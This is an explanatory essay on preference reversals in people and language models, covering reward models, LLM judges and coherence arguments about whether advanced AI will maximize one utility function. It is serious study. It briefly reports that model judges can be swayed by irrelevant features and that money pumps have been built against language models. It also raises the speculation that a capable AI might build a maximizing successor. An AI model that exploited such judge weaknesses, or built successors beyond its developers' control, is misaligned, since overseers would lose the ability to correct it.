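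A model often prefers one of two answers that it has rated equally. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 gave tied scores to 3,662 pairs of answers in which one was better by the study's reference standard. When asked to compare the two directly, it chose one 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found that scores and comparisons conflicted in 23.3% of pairs, counting ties, when Llama 3.1 70B was the judge. Using a finer scale and averaging over the scores the judge might have given reduced this to 14.9%. So a coarse scale explains only part of the conflict between ratings and comparisons.

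It isn't clear whether comparisons or ratings are more reliable. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts who judged the look of images agreed more closely when they compared pairs than when they rated images singly. Some experts were harsher than others, and their average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. But comparisons may be easier to manipulate when the judge is a model. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) added features that a model judge liked but that didn't improve the answers. This flipped about 35% of its comparisons but only 9% of its absolute scores.

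The way feedback is collected can affect the trained system. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its rankings, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the chosen answers with those of a reference model, the reward model trained on rankings raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were about 4 and 5 points, respectively. Rankings therefore looked much better for training only when the evaluation also used comparisons.

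### What one reward score does with a reversal

Developers usually turn comparisons into a reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, note that this is another name for the Boltzmann model. If r is the score, the probability that people prefer answer a to answer b is

P(a over b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

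Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a gap of 1.39 gives 80%.

Suppose annotators judge which of two bets an assistant should recommend. 80% favor the P-bet when asked which bet they would rather play, but only 30% do when asked which is worth more money. The dataset contains equal numbers of both kinds of judgment, so 55% of all judgments favor the P-bet.

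| Annotators' instructions | Favor the P-bet | Gap if the reward model sees the instructions | Gap if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which would you rather play? | 80% | 1.39 | 0.20 |
| Which is worth more money? | 30% | −0.85 | 0.20 |

A reward model whose input omits the instructions averages the judgments and always scores the P-bet slightly higher. If the input includes them, the model learns the reversal and will reward it.

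The average looks consistent, but it depends on how often the developers used each set of instructions. If 70% of the judgments had come from the question about money, the P-bet would have won only 45% of the time, and the $-bet would have scored higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with more than two answers, a model that can't see the context ranks them by Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives.

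*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) gives each answer a score that depends on the context and examines when such scores can represent people's judgments. Even these scores can't do so if the majority's preferences form a cycle within a single context.

Even a reward model that averages the judgments may leave the final model inconsistent. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the standard theoretical result for this kind of training:

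new probability ∝ base model's probability × e^(β × score)

Here β sets how strongly the scores affect the model. Suppose the base model picks the P-bet 80% of the time when asked which bet it would play, and 30% of the time when asked which is worth more. If the P-bet scores 0.20 higher than the other bet and β is 2, training raises those figures to 86% and 39%. The preference reversal remains, because the model still usually picks the P-bet to play but rates the other bet as worth more. A much larger β would make the model favor the P-bet under both questions.

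The reward model also starts out as a language model, so the text it learned from can affect how it scores answers. Christian and colleagues cite two reward models that the same developer trained on the same judgments. When the models scored answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the top answers were versions of "Love" for the one built on Gemma and versions of "Freedom" for the one built on Llama. In the researchers' own experiments, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to offset such differences between Llama and Gemma, and Qwen still differed from both. These findings concern inherited values rather than contradictions, but they are further evidence that human judgments don't overwrite what a model learned from text.

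### Recall, personas and option order

Models could also show humanlike reversals without weighing odds and prizes the way people do. They might, for example, be repeating published results, as the digital twins seemed to do with the organ donation question. The 2023 test of the certainty effect used problems close to the originals, so recall could have affected it too. But recall is hard to confirm from the training data. Vo and colleagues searched one model's instruction data for the source of its biased answers and could trace only a small fraction of them to a particular example.

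A model may also take on different personas, cautious in one session and bold in the next, so that its answers conflict only across sessions.

A random mix of personas can't explain a lopsided pattern of reversals, though. If a share m of sessions are cautious whatever the question, the usual reversal and its opposite each occur with probability m(1 − m). For the usual kind to be more common, the question has to affect which persona appears. If 80% of choosing sessions and 35% of pricing sessions are cautious, the usual reversal occurs 52% of the time and the opposite one 7%. The question then still changes how the model weighs odds against prizes, but unlike in ordinary construction, that weighting should stay the same for the rest of the session.

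Pooled answers can't show whether a model's inconsistency comes from a group of people with different values or from a single person who chooses irrationally. In the framework of Siththaranjan and colleagues, both are cases of a hidden variable that affects the judgments.

Among the sources of a model's inconsistency, the order of the options has the least to do with human preferences. According to *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), this position bias is by far the most discussed failure of models that compare answers. The paper also links inconsistent verdicts to how close the two answers are, which is a concern for tests that use nearly tied bets.

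Showing every pair in both orders doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose a model always picks whichever bet comes first, but prices the $-bet higher 80% of the time. With both orders, it chooses the P-bet exactly half the time, so it makes the usual reversal in 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, of cases and the opposite reversal in 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. The rates in the 2026 reversal experiment were 38.9% and 9.5% at the lowest reasoning setting, so those averages alone don't rule out a large effect of option order.

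Order can't explain all of the models' choices, however. If a model chooses only by position, its total inconsistency rate is 50%, whatever prices it gives. At the highest reasoning setting the total was 30.7%, so the models must often have preferred one option regardless of position.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Three changes to the reversal experiment would help to separate these explanations. The researcher could use new numbers and disguise the bets as, say, a choice between two suppliers. The model could choose and set prices in a single session. And the analysis could include only pairs in which the model picks the same bet in both orders. The explanations make different predictions about the usual reversals:

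| Source of the reversals | Disguised bets | Single session | Only pairs with a stable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of published experiments | Fade | Persist | Persist |
| Personas that last for a session | Persist | Fade | Persist |
| Option order | Persist | Persist | Fade |
| Weights that change with each question | Persist | Persist | Persist |

In a single session, a model can see the bet it chose and adjust its prices to match, so it could choose between the bets in some pairs and price the bets in others. If personas are responsible, sessions with more P-bet choices should also have lower prices for the $-bets. Dropping pairs with unstable choices would also remove many near ties, where reversals are probably most common whatever their cause, so the remaining pairs should be compared with others whose bets are equally close in value. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*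 (2025) already measures the effect of swapping the order separately from contradictions across a whole set of answers.

A stronger test of recall would change the training text. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in training text, and the results suggest that a phrase can affect a model through what it accompanied in training as well as through its meaning. A researcher could similarly train one copy of a model on invented reports in which people choose the $-bet and price the P-bet higher, and another copy on reports of the real result. If the two copies then showed opposite reversals, training on published findings could be enough to produce the effect. If both kept the usual pattern, the rest of their training would be the more likely source.

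## What coherence arguments show about an agent whose tradeoffs shift

Whatever makes a model's tradeoffs shift, more capable systems might stop shifting them if the shifts are costly. The coherence argument is a reason to think they are. It has two premises:

1. An agent whose choices don't fit any expected utility function is liable to follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that leaves it worse off than another available strategy in some respect it cares about and better off in none.
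2. Sufficiently capable agents won't follow dominated strategies.

If both premises are true, sufficiently capable agents will behave as if they maximize expected utility. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) adds a third premise, that knowing this about an agent helps to predict what it will do. The argument is useful in practice only if this premise is also true.

The first premise draws on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. An agent's preferences among gambles fit an expected utility function exactly when they meet four conditions:

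| Condition | What it requires | Someone who breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent | Can't rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album, even with a dollar added to the egg |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Prefers the P-bet to the $-bet, the $-bet to $9, and $9 to the P-bet |
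| Independence | Mixing the same third outcome into two gambles, at the same odds, doesn't change which is better | Takes $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000, but a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000 |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B than C, the agent would risk C to get A when C is unlikely enough, but not when C is likely enough | Won't accept any risk of sudden death, however small, to get two candy bars instead of one |

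The egg comes from Thornley (2023), in *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, and the candy bars from Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*.

### Which condition a reversal breaks

The theorem assumes procedure invariance, meaning that an agent has a single set of preferences that stays the same however someone asks about them. A person who ranks the P-bet first when choosing and the $-bet first when pricing might meet all four conditions within each task. The person's answers violate transitivity only when the two tasks are combined.

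An agent violates completeness instead if it neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer whichever pot gains a dollar, but adding a dollar to the egg or the album may not make her prefer it.

Some apparent reversals could be gaps of this kind. According to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), Eliaz and Ok have argued that incomplete preferences are compatible with preference reversals. Suppose a woman can't rank the P-bet against any sum between $6 and $8, or the $-bet against any sum between $3 and $12. To be sure of a good sale, she asks about $8 for the P-bet and $12 for the $-bet. She can't rank the bets against each other either, so she picks the P-bet on a whim. Her preferences don't conflict, even though she priced the $-bet higher and chose the P-bet. A dealer also can't count on selling her the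 $-bet for $12, because she would be sure of a good purchase only at a price below $3.

This probably doesn't explain most human reversals, since the students who contradicted themselves in 1971 had reported fairly strong preferences when they chose. But it is a reason to be careful with forced choices. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that a fully rational agent can look only partly rational when it is forced to choose between options it can't compare. It also points out that the human judgments used to train AI models generally come from such forced choices.

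### Waste without an adversary

The most persuasive case for the first premise doesn't involve a dealer. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) describes a hospital administrator named Robert who has $100 million to spend. He could buy a $100,000 dialysis machine that will save three lives, a $1 million liver transplant that will save one, or $10,000 of hygiene training that will save an expected 100. If he wants only to save as many lives as possible, he should fund projects below some price per life and reject those above it. An observer could then describe him as putting a dollar value on a life, even if he would never name one.

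Now suppose one ward pays up to $10 million per life saved, while another refuses to pay $2 million. Moving $10 million from the first to the second costs one life and saves five. For any sum M and prices p₁ and p₂, the gain in lives from moving the money is

M/p₂ − M/p₁

With M at $10 million, the gain is 5 − 1 = 4. It disappears only when the two prices are equal. The hospital saves fewer people than it could, even though nobody is exploiting it, because it weighs money against lives differently in two places.

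The example works only if the hospital can move the money and the second ward turned away five patients it could have saved at $2 million each. Robert must also count every life equally and not value money for its own sake. Yudkowsky also notes that the projects have to be small relative to the budget. Robert can't afford a $200 million project that would save 100,000 lives, even though it would be a bargain.

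The argument doesn't need to assume that all lives count equally. Yudkowsky gives the example of Alice, who has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples and another for three. She ends up with five apples and one orange, which is worse than where she started as long as she wants apples at all, however she values oranges relative to apples.

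Even a perfectly efficient hospital wouldn't keep the same price per life forever. If its budget doubled, it could afford more expensive ways of saving lives, and its cutoff would rise. A utility function can also make Alice's exchange rate depend on how many apples and oranges she already has. The hospital example shows that options competing for the same money should be held to the same price per life, which is a weaker conclusion than that an agent should have one fixed set of weights in every situation.

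### Gaps and the policy that protects them

Thornley argues that no theorem establishes the first premise. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem connects the four conditions to a utility function but does not involve losses. Dutch book arguments, which concern sets of bets that guarantee a loss, constrain an agent's beliefs rather than its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. One can prove that an agent safe from money pumps has no preference cycles, but Thornley replies that this is not enough to show that the agent has a utility function.

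A commenter on Thornley's post objected that the theorems are real and that completeness is a reasonable assumption, and asked for a concrete example of a powerful, useful system with incomplete preferences. Part of this dispute is about what counts as a "coherence theorem," but it matters more whether incomplete preferences lead to losses for an agent.

An agent can lose money through trades that don't go against its preferences. Suppose it has no preference between an egg and an album, or between the album and the egg minus a dollar. It might swap the egg for the album, then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, and end up a dollar poorer. Thornley's remedy is a policy of never choosing something worse than an option already turned down. Having given up the egg, the agent refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences either, since it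 has none between those two.

Thornley shows that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. The classic preference reversal fails the first condition. Before the last trade, the man who lost $2 to the money pump has paid $9 and holds a P-bet that he values at $7. If the dealer offers him $7.10 for it, he must refuse under the policy because that is less than the $9 he gave up, even though by his own prices he prefers the $7.10. The policy therefore stops the pump only by requiring him to act against one of his preferences.

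He could avoid this conflict by treating his shifting weights as a gap in his preferences. Suppose his weight on probability varies between 0.4 and 0.65, depending on the question. He could prefer one option to another only when it is better at every weight in that range. He would then have no preference between the two bets, though he would still prefer either bet to the same bet with a smaller prize, and Thornley's policy would protect him. If he instead acts on whichever weight the question prompts, he has two complete rankings, and a dealer can exploit the difference between them.

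### Replies to the policy

Gustafsson's reply is that policies like this one give weight to a sunk cost. Once the egg is gone, he argues, only the options still open should matter. If they are all that matters, even a cautious agent can lose money. Suppose it owns the egg and faces up to four offers, and accepting any of them ends the dealing:

| Offer | If it accepts | What it expects if it refuses |
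|---|---|---|
| 1 | The egg, minus $1 | The egg minus $2, or the album |
| 2 | The egg, minus $2 | The album |
| 3 | The album | The egg, or the album minus $1 |
| 4 | The album, minus $1 | The egg |

The agent works backward. At offer 4, it could accept or refuse. At offer 3, refusing might leave it with the album minus $1 and can't lead to anything it prefers to the album, so a cautious agent would accept. At offer 2, it could again accept or refuse. At offer 1, refusing might leave it with the egg minus $2 and can't lead to anything it prefers to the egg minus $1, so it accepts. It therefore pays $1 to keep an egg that it could have kept for nothing by refusing every offer.

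Thornley's policy blocks this pump too, because an agent that has refused the egg minus $1 won't later accept the egg minus $2. Gustafsson accepts that his argument would fail if rationality required agents to stick to their plans in such cases, but he doesn't think it is irrational to abandon a plan when the alternative is no less preferred. This matters less for predicting a machine than for a theory of rationality, because a machine could follow the policy whether or not rationality requires it.

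Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences has a reason to fill them. Their example is two friends who share a pizza, each of whom can veto a swap. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but can't rank anchovy against either. John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni.

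The friends could sign a contract to give up some vetoes. Suppose that without it they would have mushroom on 40 nights out of 100, anchovy on 30 and pepperoni on 30. If the contract turns ten mushroom nights into anchovy and ten anchovy nights into pepperoni, they have mushroom on 30 nights, anchovy on 30 and pepperoni on 40, which leaves both better off. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that such contracts would eventually make the pair act like a single agent with complete preferences.

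Thornley responded that a pair who could foresee the trades would get the same gains without a contract, by rejecting any sequence of trades that was worse than another for one of them and better for neither. Without that foresight, they wouldn't know what they had missed, so they would have no reason to change. Wentworth answered that an agent can plan ahead without knowing exactly which trades it will be offered. Thornley extended the rule to uncertain offers, but acknowledged that a designer might still choose complete preferences for a shortsighted agent.

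A later proof supports part of Thornley's position. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) showed that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid sure losses, even under uncertainty, by following a similar rule. One worry is that the rule might gradually complete their preferences, because each choice limits later ones. Petersen compares such an agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off toward the hay, its destination is predictable, but it still doesn't prefer hay to water. Petersen also proved that when agents don't know what decisions lie ahead, there are limits on how closely their behavior can come to resemble that of agents with complete preferences.

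*A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) also argues for completeness, but from general principles about when one prospect is better than another rather than from money pumps. A defender of incomplete preferences could reject one of those principles.

### Pumping someone who can see ahead

Circular preferences are harder to defend than gaps. Someone who sees the whole series of trades coming can often refuse one early enough to escape, but Gustafsson found a pump that works because its victim looks ahead. Suppose a man holds the P-bet and really does prefer it to the $-bet, the $-bet to $9, and $9 to the P-bet. He knows that he will get up to three offers, and that accepting one ends the dealing:

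1. Pay 10 cents and keep the P-bet.
2. Swap the P-bet for the $-bet.
3. Swap the P-bet for $9.

He would accept the third offer, since he prefers $9 to the P-bet. So the second offer is effectively a choice between the $-bet and $9, and he would take the $-bet. That makes the first offer a choice between the $-bet and the P-bet minus 10 cents. If he prefers the P-bet to the $-bet by more than 10 cents, he pays 10 cents to keep the P-bet, although he could have kept it for free.

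He could escape by resolving to refuse all three offers and sticking to that plan. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) describes agents that avoid dominated strategies in this way even though they depart from expected utility. But when the third offer comes, he has to turn down $9 even though he prefers it to the P-bet, and Gustafsson considers that refusal irrational.

Gustafsson's argument against cyclic preferences doesn't assume completeness, so it would still hold if Thornley is right about preferential gaps. Gustafsson's arguments for full transitivity and the standard form of independence do assume completeness. Few of the human reversals diagnosed in 1990 came from cyclic preferences, though. In the rest, the dealer's success depends on how he words his offers. If he only asks the person to choose between options, the person may choose consistently, and then the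 dealer gains nothing.

Gustafsson found only something close to a money pump against agents that violate continuity. Such an agent will pay a fixed sum to avoid an arbitrarily small risk, which may be unwise but isn't a guaranteed loss. Bales rejects the first premise of the coherence argument for this reason.

### Whether the loss is worth preventing

Bales also rejects the second premise. Company boards face strong competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, then the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Boards still use majority voting, presumably because these cycles rarely cause losses or because the benefits of voting are larger.

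Consistency would protect an agent only from losses that inconsistency would actually cause, and a rival could still use fraud or force. It also takes effort that the agent could put into something else, such as understanding financial markets better. For an agent with a detailed model of the world, choosing exactly as expected utility theory requires is computationally intractable.

However, an agent can resist exploitation without being perfectly consistent. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a standard for beliefs that requires only that no trader with limited computing power and limited risk can make unlimited profits from an agent's probabilities. Bales accepts a weaker version of the coherence argument, in which the threat of losses pushes agents toward maximizing expected utility mainly in situations they often meet or where others are likely to exploit them.

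Katja Grace, an AI researcher, has questioned why the agent should regard the outcome as a loss, as most of this discussion assumes. Suppose an agent considers an apple worth $1 and also worth $2. It starts with four apples, willingly trades two of them for $2, then willingly spends the $2 on one apple, which leaves it with three. It would also accept trading one apple for $2 and then the $2 for two apples, which would take it back to four, so by its own exchange rates three apples are as good as four.

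Economists represent an agent's tradeoffs with indifference curves, which connect combinations of goods that the agent likes equally. Suppose a graph has apples on one axis and dollars on the other. If the agent always trades at $1 an apple, its curves are parallel lines, and moving along one never takes it to a better or worse line. If it also trades at $2 an apple, it has a second set of lines that cross the first. The agent can then get from any combination to any other by switching lines where they cross, without making a trade it objects to, so it is implicitly indifferent between all combinations.

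Saying that the agent lost an apple therefore means trusting its preference for more apples over the exchange rates that led to the loss. An agent with circular preferences may even see making them consistent as a mistake. Bales imagines an AI system that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A training a successor. If the successor has consistent preferences and ranks A above C, it will pay to replace C with A. The original system prefers C to A, so it would consider that paying for something worse.

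In the apple case, the agent prefers four apples to three at either exchange rate, so it is worse off by both of its valuations. Likewise, saving five people is better than saving one by the standards of both hospital wards. But to notice the loss, the agent has to compare where it started with where it ended, and an agent that judges each trade separately never does.

### Writing the context into the utility function

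Another way to defend shifting tradeoffs is to say that the agent has one utility function, u(x, c), which depends on both the option x and the context c. The weights used earlier to explain the classic reversal give these values:

| Context | u(P-bet, c) | u($-bet, c) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Pricing | 0.47 | 0.68 |

The contradiction is gone because the P-bet when choosing and the P-bet when pricing now count as different outcomes. Bales shows that redescribing outcomes in this way can make any behavior consistent. Suppose someone pays a penny to trade an apple for a banana, another to trade the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. They might value a banana most at first, then a carrot, then an apple.

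But if we accept this defense, the theory no longer predicts fixed weights. Someone who knows how the agent trades off odds against prizes when choosing can't infer how it will do so when pricing. Bales therefore rejects the third premise unless there are independent grounds for limiting which utility functions an agent might have.

Some contexts belong in a utility function, such as whether it is raining when an agent values an umbrella. Gustafsson would treat two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. His example is someone who prefers staying home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. Staying home might be cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, and a person may reasonably care about that, so it could count as a different outcome from staying home when the alternative is Rome. A difference in a question's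 wording would rarely meet this test. Gustafsson acknowledges that the test relies on a substantive view about what people can rationally care about, which goes beyond the formal theory.

Whether moving the $10 million is an improvement depends on the choice of context. If the hospital really values a life in the first ward five times as much as a life in the second, the transfer gains it nothing by its own standards. It is an improvement only if a life counts the same in both wards.

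### When shifting tradeoffs cost something

For shifting tradeoffs to cost an agent anything, all of these conditions must hold:

1. Resources can move between the contexts, or a series of trades connects them.
2. The agent faces real options at prices between its different exchange rates. If no ward could save a life for anything between $2 million and $10 million, the difference in prices would waste nothing.
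3. The context isn't part of what the agent values.
4. The agent acts on each momentary weighting, with no plan or policy that rules out dominated results.
5. There is something it wants more of under every weighting, so that the result counts as a loss.

The hospital meets all five conditions if nobody oversees both budgets. Someone who prices a bet one year and chooses between bets the next, without trading either, fails the first condition.

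Even when an agent does incur a loss, it has a reason to change only if the loss is greater than what it would give up to prevent it. The loss also doesn't determine which exchange rate the agent should adopt. Alice could avoid her loss by always valuing an orange at two apples, or always at four.

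## Whether human inconsistency predicts inconsistency in advanced AI

People run hospitals, build computers and prove theorems, even though the tradeoffs they make depend on how a question is asked. Inconsistency can cause losses, but people still don't have one fixed set of weights for these tradeoffs after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution and decades of individual learning. So an agent can be very capable without having a single utility function. Several writers go further and predict that advanced AI will also be inconsistent.

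Humans show that an intelligent agent's tradeoffs can keep shifting. Predicting the same of advanced AI requires a reason to think that whatever causes this in humans will also be present in AI, and writers disagree about what the cause is.

### Values learned in pieces

In 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory, the idea that human values come from reinforcement, in which a reward strengthens whatever led to it. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research center where Turner was then a postdoc, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile activates the brain's reward center, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke. Those thoughts then have more influence on what the person does in similar situations. Pope and Turner call each such influence a shard.

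If values form this way, it is unsurprising that people's tradeoffs shift. Haggling may have taught a woman to focus on the size of the prize when she prices a bet, while games taught her to focus on the odds when she chooses between bets. She would then show the classic preference reversal, choosing the bet with the better odds but putting a higher price on the one with the larger prize.

The argument for extending this to machines is that developers often train AI systems with reinforcement too, as *Shard theory: is it true for humans?* points out. In a 2023 episode of the podcast AXRP, Pope discussed whether superhuman AI will be a ruthless optimizer of one utility function or "a mishmash of contextually activated desires." The argument is weaker if people inherit some of their biases, because nothing in AI training corresponds to the genes responsible. A model could still learn those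 biases from human text.

The pseudonymous DragonGod (2023) argues from evolution instead in *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, a post they call low-confidence speculation. An agent has strong coherence if its decisions approximately maximize the expected value of one fixed utility function. Evolution selected mammals only for passing on their genes, but they came to value play, friendship and love for their own sake. DragonGod concludes that selecting a system for high performance doesn't usually produce one with a fixed goal, and asks for demonstrations of systems that become more coherent as developers scale them up.

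This argument runs together two things. An agent can want many things and still have a single utility function, such as

u = w₁ × paperclips + w₂ × staples

Yudkowsky has argued that a superintelligence that wants paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, is just as dangerous as one that wants only paperclips. That is a fair reply to an argument from the variety of human values, but not to one from preference reversals, because the woman with the two bets wants only money and the weight she gives to each feature of a bet still shifts.

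### Counting utility functions

Some people argue that context-dependent preferences are more common among possible agents than fixed ones. Suppose an agent ranks three outcomes in each of four contexts. There are six possible rankings, so there are 6⁴ = 1,296 ways to assign a ranking to each context, and only six of them use the same ranking every time. An agent picked at random would have fixed preferences less than 0.5% of the time, and this percentage shrinks rapidly as outcomes and contexts are added.

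A 2026 study of AI errors similarly argues that systems that optimize one fixed goal are a tiny fraction of all possible systems. But developers don't pick systems at random. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) responds with an argument written by Claude Opus 4.5, which is that systems that produce grammatical English are also a tiny fraction, yet training finds them.

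A more persuasive argument is that rewarding good results doesn't favor fixed preferences over shifting ones. Suppose the best route to D runs from A through B and C. One agent wants D all along and plans the route. Another wants B when it is at A, C when it is at B, and D when it is at C. They take the same steps and earn the same reward, so training on this route can't favor either. If someone later blocks the road from B to C, the first agent will look for another way to D, while the second may do almost anything.

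How far human inconsistency carries over to advanced AI depends on how varied the training is. Suppose developers train an agent to reach a destination, D, and block a different road each time. An agent that consistently aims for D will earn more reward than one with a separate desire for each place. Long and unpredictable tasks should therefore favor steadier aims, at least within the range of situations that training covers.

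### Shortcuts and limited computation

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that limited computation could cause inconsistency in AI systems as well as people. Many human biases, like the shortcuts people use to choose between options, may be sensible uses of limited computation, an idea known as resource rationality. For AI systems, they cite a proof by Camara that for a large class of utility functions, no agent can tractably make choices that both satisfy the rationality axioms and maximize the function. The agent can approximately maximize the function, but only by breaking the axioms.

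One of their examples is a person who prefers road networks with a short route through every town. With 20 towns there are about 60 quadrillion possible round trips. Clever methods avoid checking them all, but the work still grows very quickly with the number of towns, so an agent with this preference often couldn't tell which of two large networks it preferred.

Limited computation is a better basis for the analogy than a shared history of reinforcement, since it applies to every physical system. But multiplying a prize by its probability takes very little computation, so this limit should not make an advanced system contradict itself about P-bets and $-bets as people do. Its inconsistencies should appear on problems that are hard for it, where people may not be able to recognize them.

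### Pressure without a guarantee

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace accepts that the coherence argument doesn't prove that advanced AI will have a fixed utility function, but she argues that it still identifies a pressure in that direction. An inconsistent agent may reform itself to stop its losses, its makers may reform it, or it may lose out to more consistent competitors.

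Her example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes. Later it accepts a $1 discount for limiting the user to evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the classes. Each step makes sense if the assistant weighs money against access differently each time, and either the assistant or its developer has a reason to fix that inconsistency.

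Grace expects such repairs to leave an agent close to where it started. One that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls will probably settle on about twelve. But an agent that values red balls at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days is consistent, and it has no obvious reason of its own to change, though its owner could pressure it to. If you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and your AI buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday, together you have wasted money.

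AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), also mainly by Grace, lists four conditions that an agent must meet before the pressure changes it without outside help. People often fail them. AI systems may fail them too, but their developers can step in:

| Condition | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the inconsistency | Some of the men interviewed in 1971 saw it only after a walk through a money pump | Developers can put thousands of paired questions to identical copies |
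| Face a large enough loss | Usually a few cents in experiments, and scattered over a lifetime outside them | Every copy shares the flaw, and an attacker can search for it in private |
| Want to change because of the loss | Two of the 11 men interviewed refused to change any answer | Unclear for the model, but its users and developers lose money |
| Be able to change | Slowly, through practice, and often only for similar tasks | Developers can retrain the model |

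Memory is less clearly an advantage for AI. A model that starts each session with no memory of earlier ones can't compare the price it sets today with the choice it made yesterday unless someone gives it a record, while a person might at least vaguely remember the choice. But with complete records, a model could check its past decisions far more thoroughly than a person could.

Language models can be exploited. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites work by Chadwick and colleagues, who built money pumps against language models and sets of bets on which the models were sure to lose.

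Grace acknowledges that the pressure toward consistency can't be very strong, since it hasn't made humans consistent in hundreds of thousands of years. But she doubts that this is much evidence about machines. Well-designed computers have matched achievements that took biological and cultural evolution that long, and people may have had reasons to stay inconsistent, for example if hypocrisy benefits social animals. The human record is therefore weak evidence about systems that people can deliberately test and retrain.

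In the comments on DragonGod's post, one reader suggests that agents will resolve conflicts among the things they care about without ever becoming maximizers of one function, because becoming one would mean changing themselves in ways they don't want. Another answers that such agents could still build a successor that is a maximizer. DragonGod responds that nobody knows how to design a sophisticated intelligence directly, and that existing training methods don't produce maximizers. That may be true today, but a more capable AI system might find a way to build one.

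### Training consistency directly

Developers could train a model to be consistent before inconsistency causes losses. Andrews, an economist at MIT, proposes adding penalties to training. The penalties are based on theorems that state exactly when a set of answers could have come from one set of beliefs, one utility function, or both. Developers wouldn't need to know the right answers, because the penalties depend only on how consistent the model's answers are with each other.

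| What the model does | Example of inconsistency | What the penalty measures |
|---|---|---|
| States probabilities | Gives rain 60% and no rain 50% | The guaranteed profit from betting against the model, per dollar staked |
| Divides a budget among goods at different prices | Picks each of two baskets when the other was cheaper | How far the test must shrink the budgets before the conflict disappears |
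| Buys claims that each pay $1 in one kind of weather | Buys more rain claims when they cost 60 cents and dry claims 40, then more dry claims when the prices are swapped | How large a difference in payouts the test must ignore before the conflict disappears |

The second penalty is the most closely related to tradeoffs. Suppose apples cost $1 and oranges $2, and a model spends $10 on two apples and four oranges. The prices then swap, and it spends $10 on four apples and two oranges. Each time, the other basket would have cost only $8. If more fruit is always better, no utility function can explain both purchases. The conflict disappears if the test counts a basket as affordable only when it costs no more than 80% of the budget, so the penalty is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

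The penalties are zero whenever the model's behavior can be rationalized in the relevant sense. Zero penalties also imply that the behavior can be rationalized, except that the budget penalty can be zero despite a conflict when a rejected basket costs exactly as much as the chosen one. Andrews shows that drawing the prices at random avoids this problem.

None of the penalties determines which objective the model ends up with. A model that spends its whole budget on apples at every price incurs no penalty, and neither does one that buys only oranges. As Andrews emphasizes, a fully consistent model could have terrible beliefs and goals, so developers would still need other kinds of training to choose among them.

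The method also allows some tradeoffs to keep shifting. Andrews suggests giving the model a fixed role in each batch of questions and testing consistency only within that role. A model could pass while weighing risk differently as a grocery shopper than as a retirement adviser, so passing would not require a single utility function across roles. The training would still penalize inconsistent answers to rewordings of the same problem, which would discourage framing effects. But each test asks for only one kind of answer, so the training would not penalize a model whose choices conflict with the prices it assigns.

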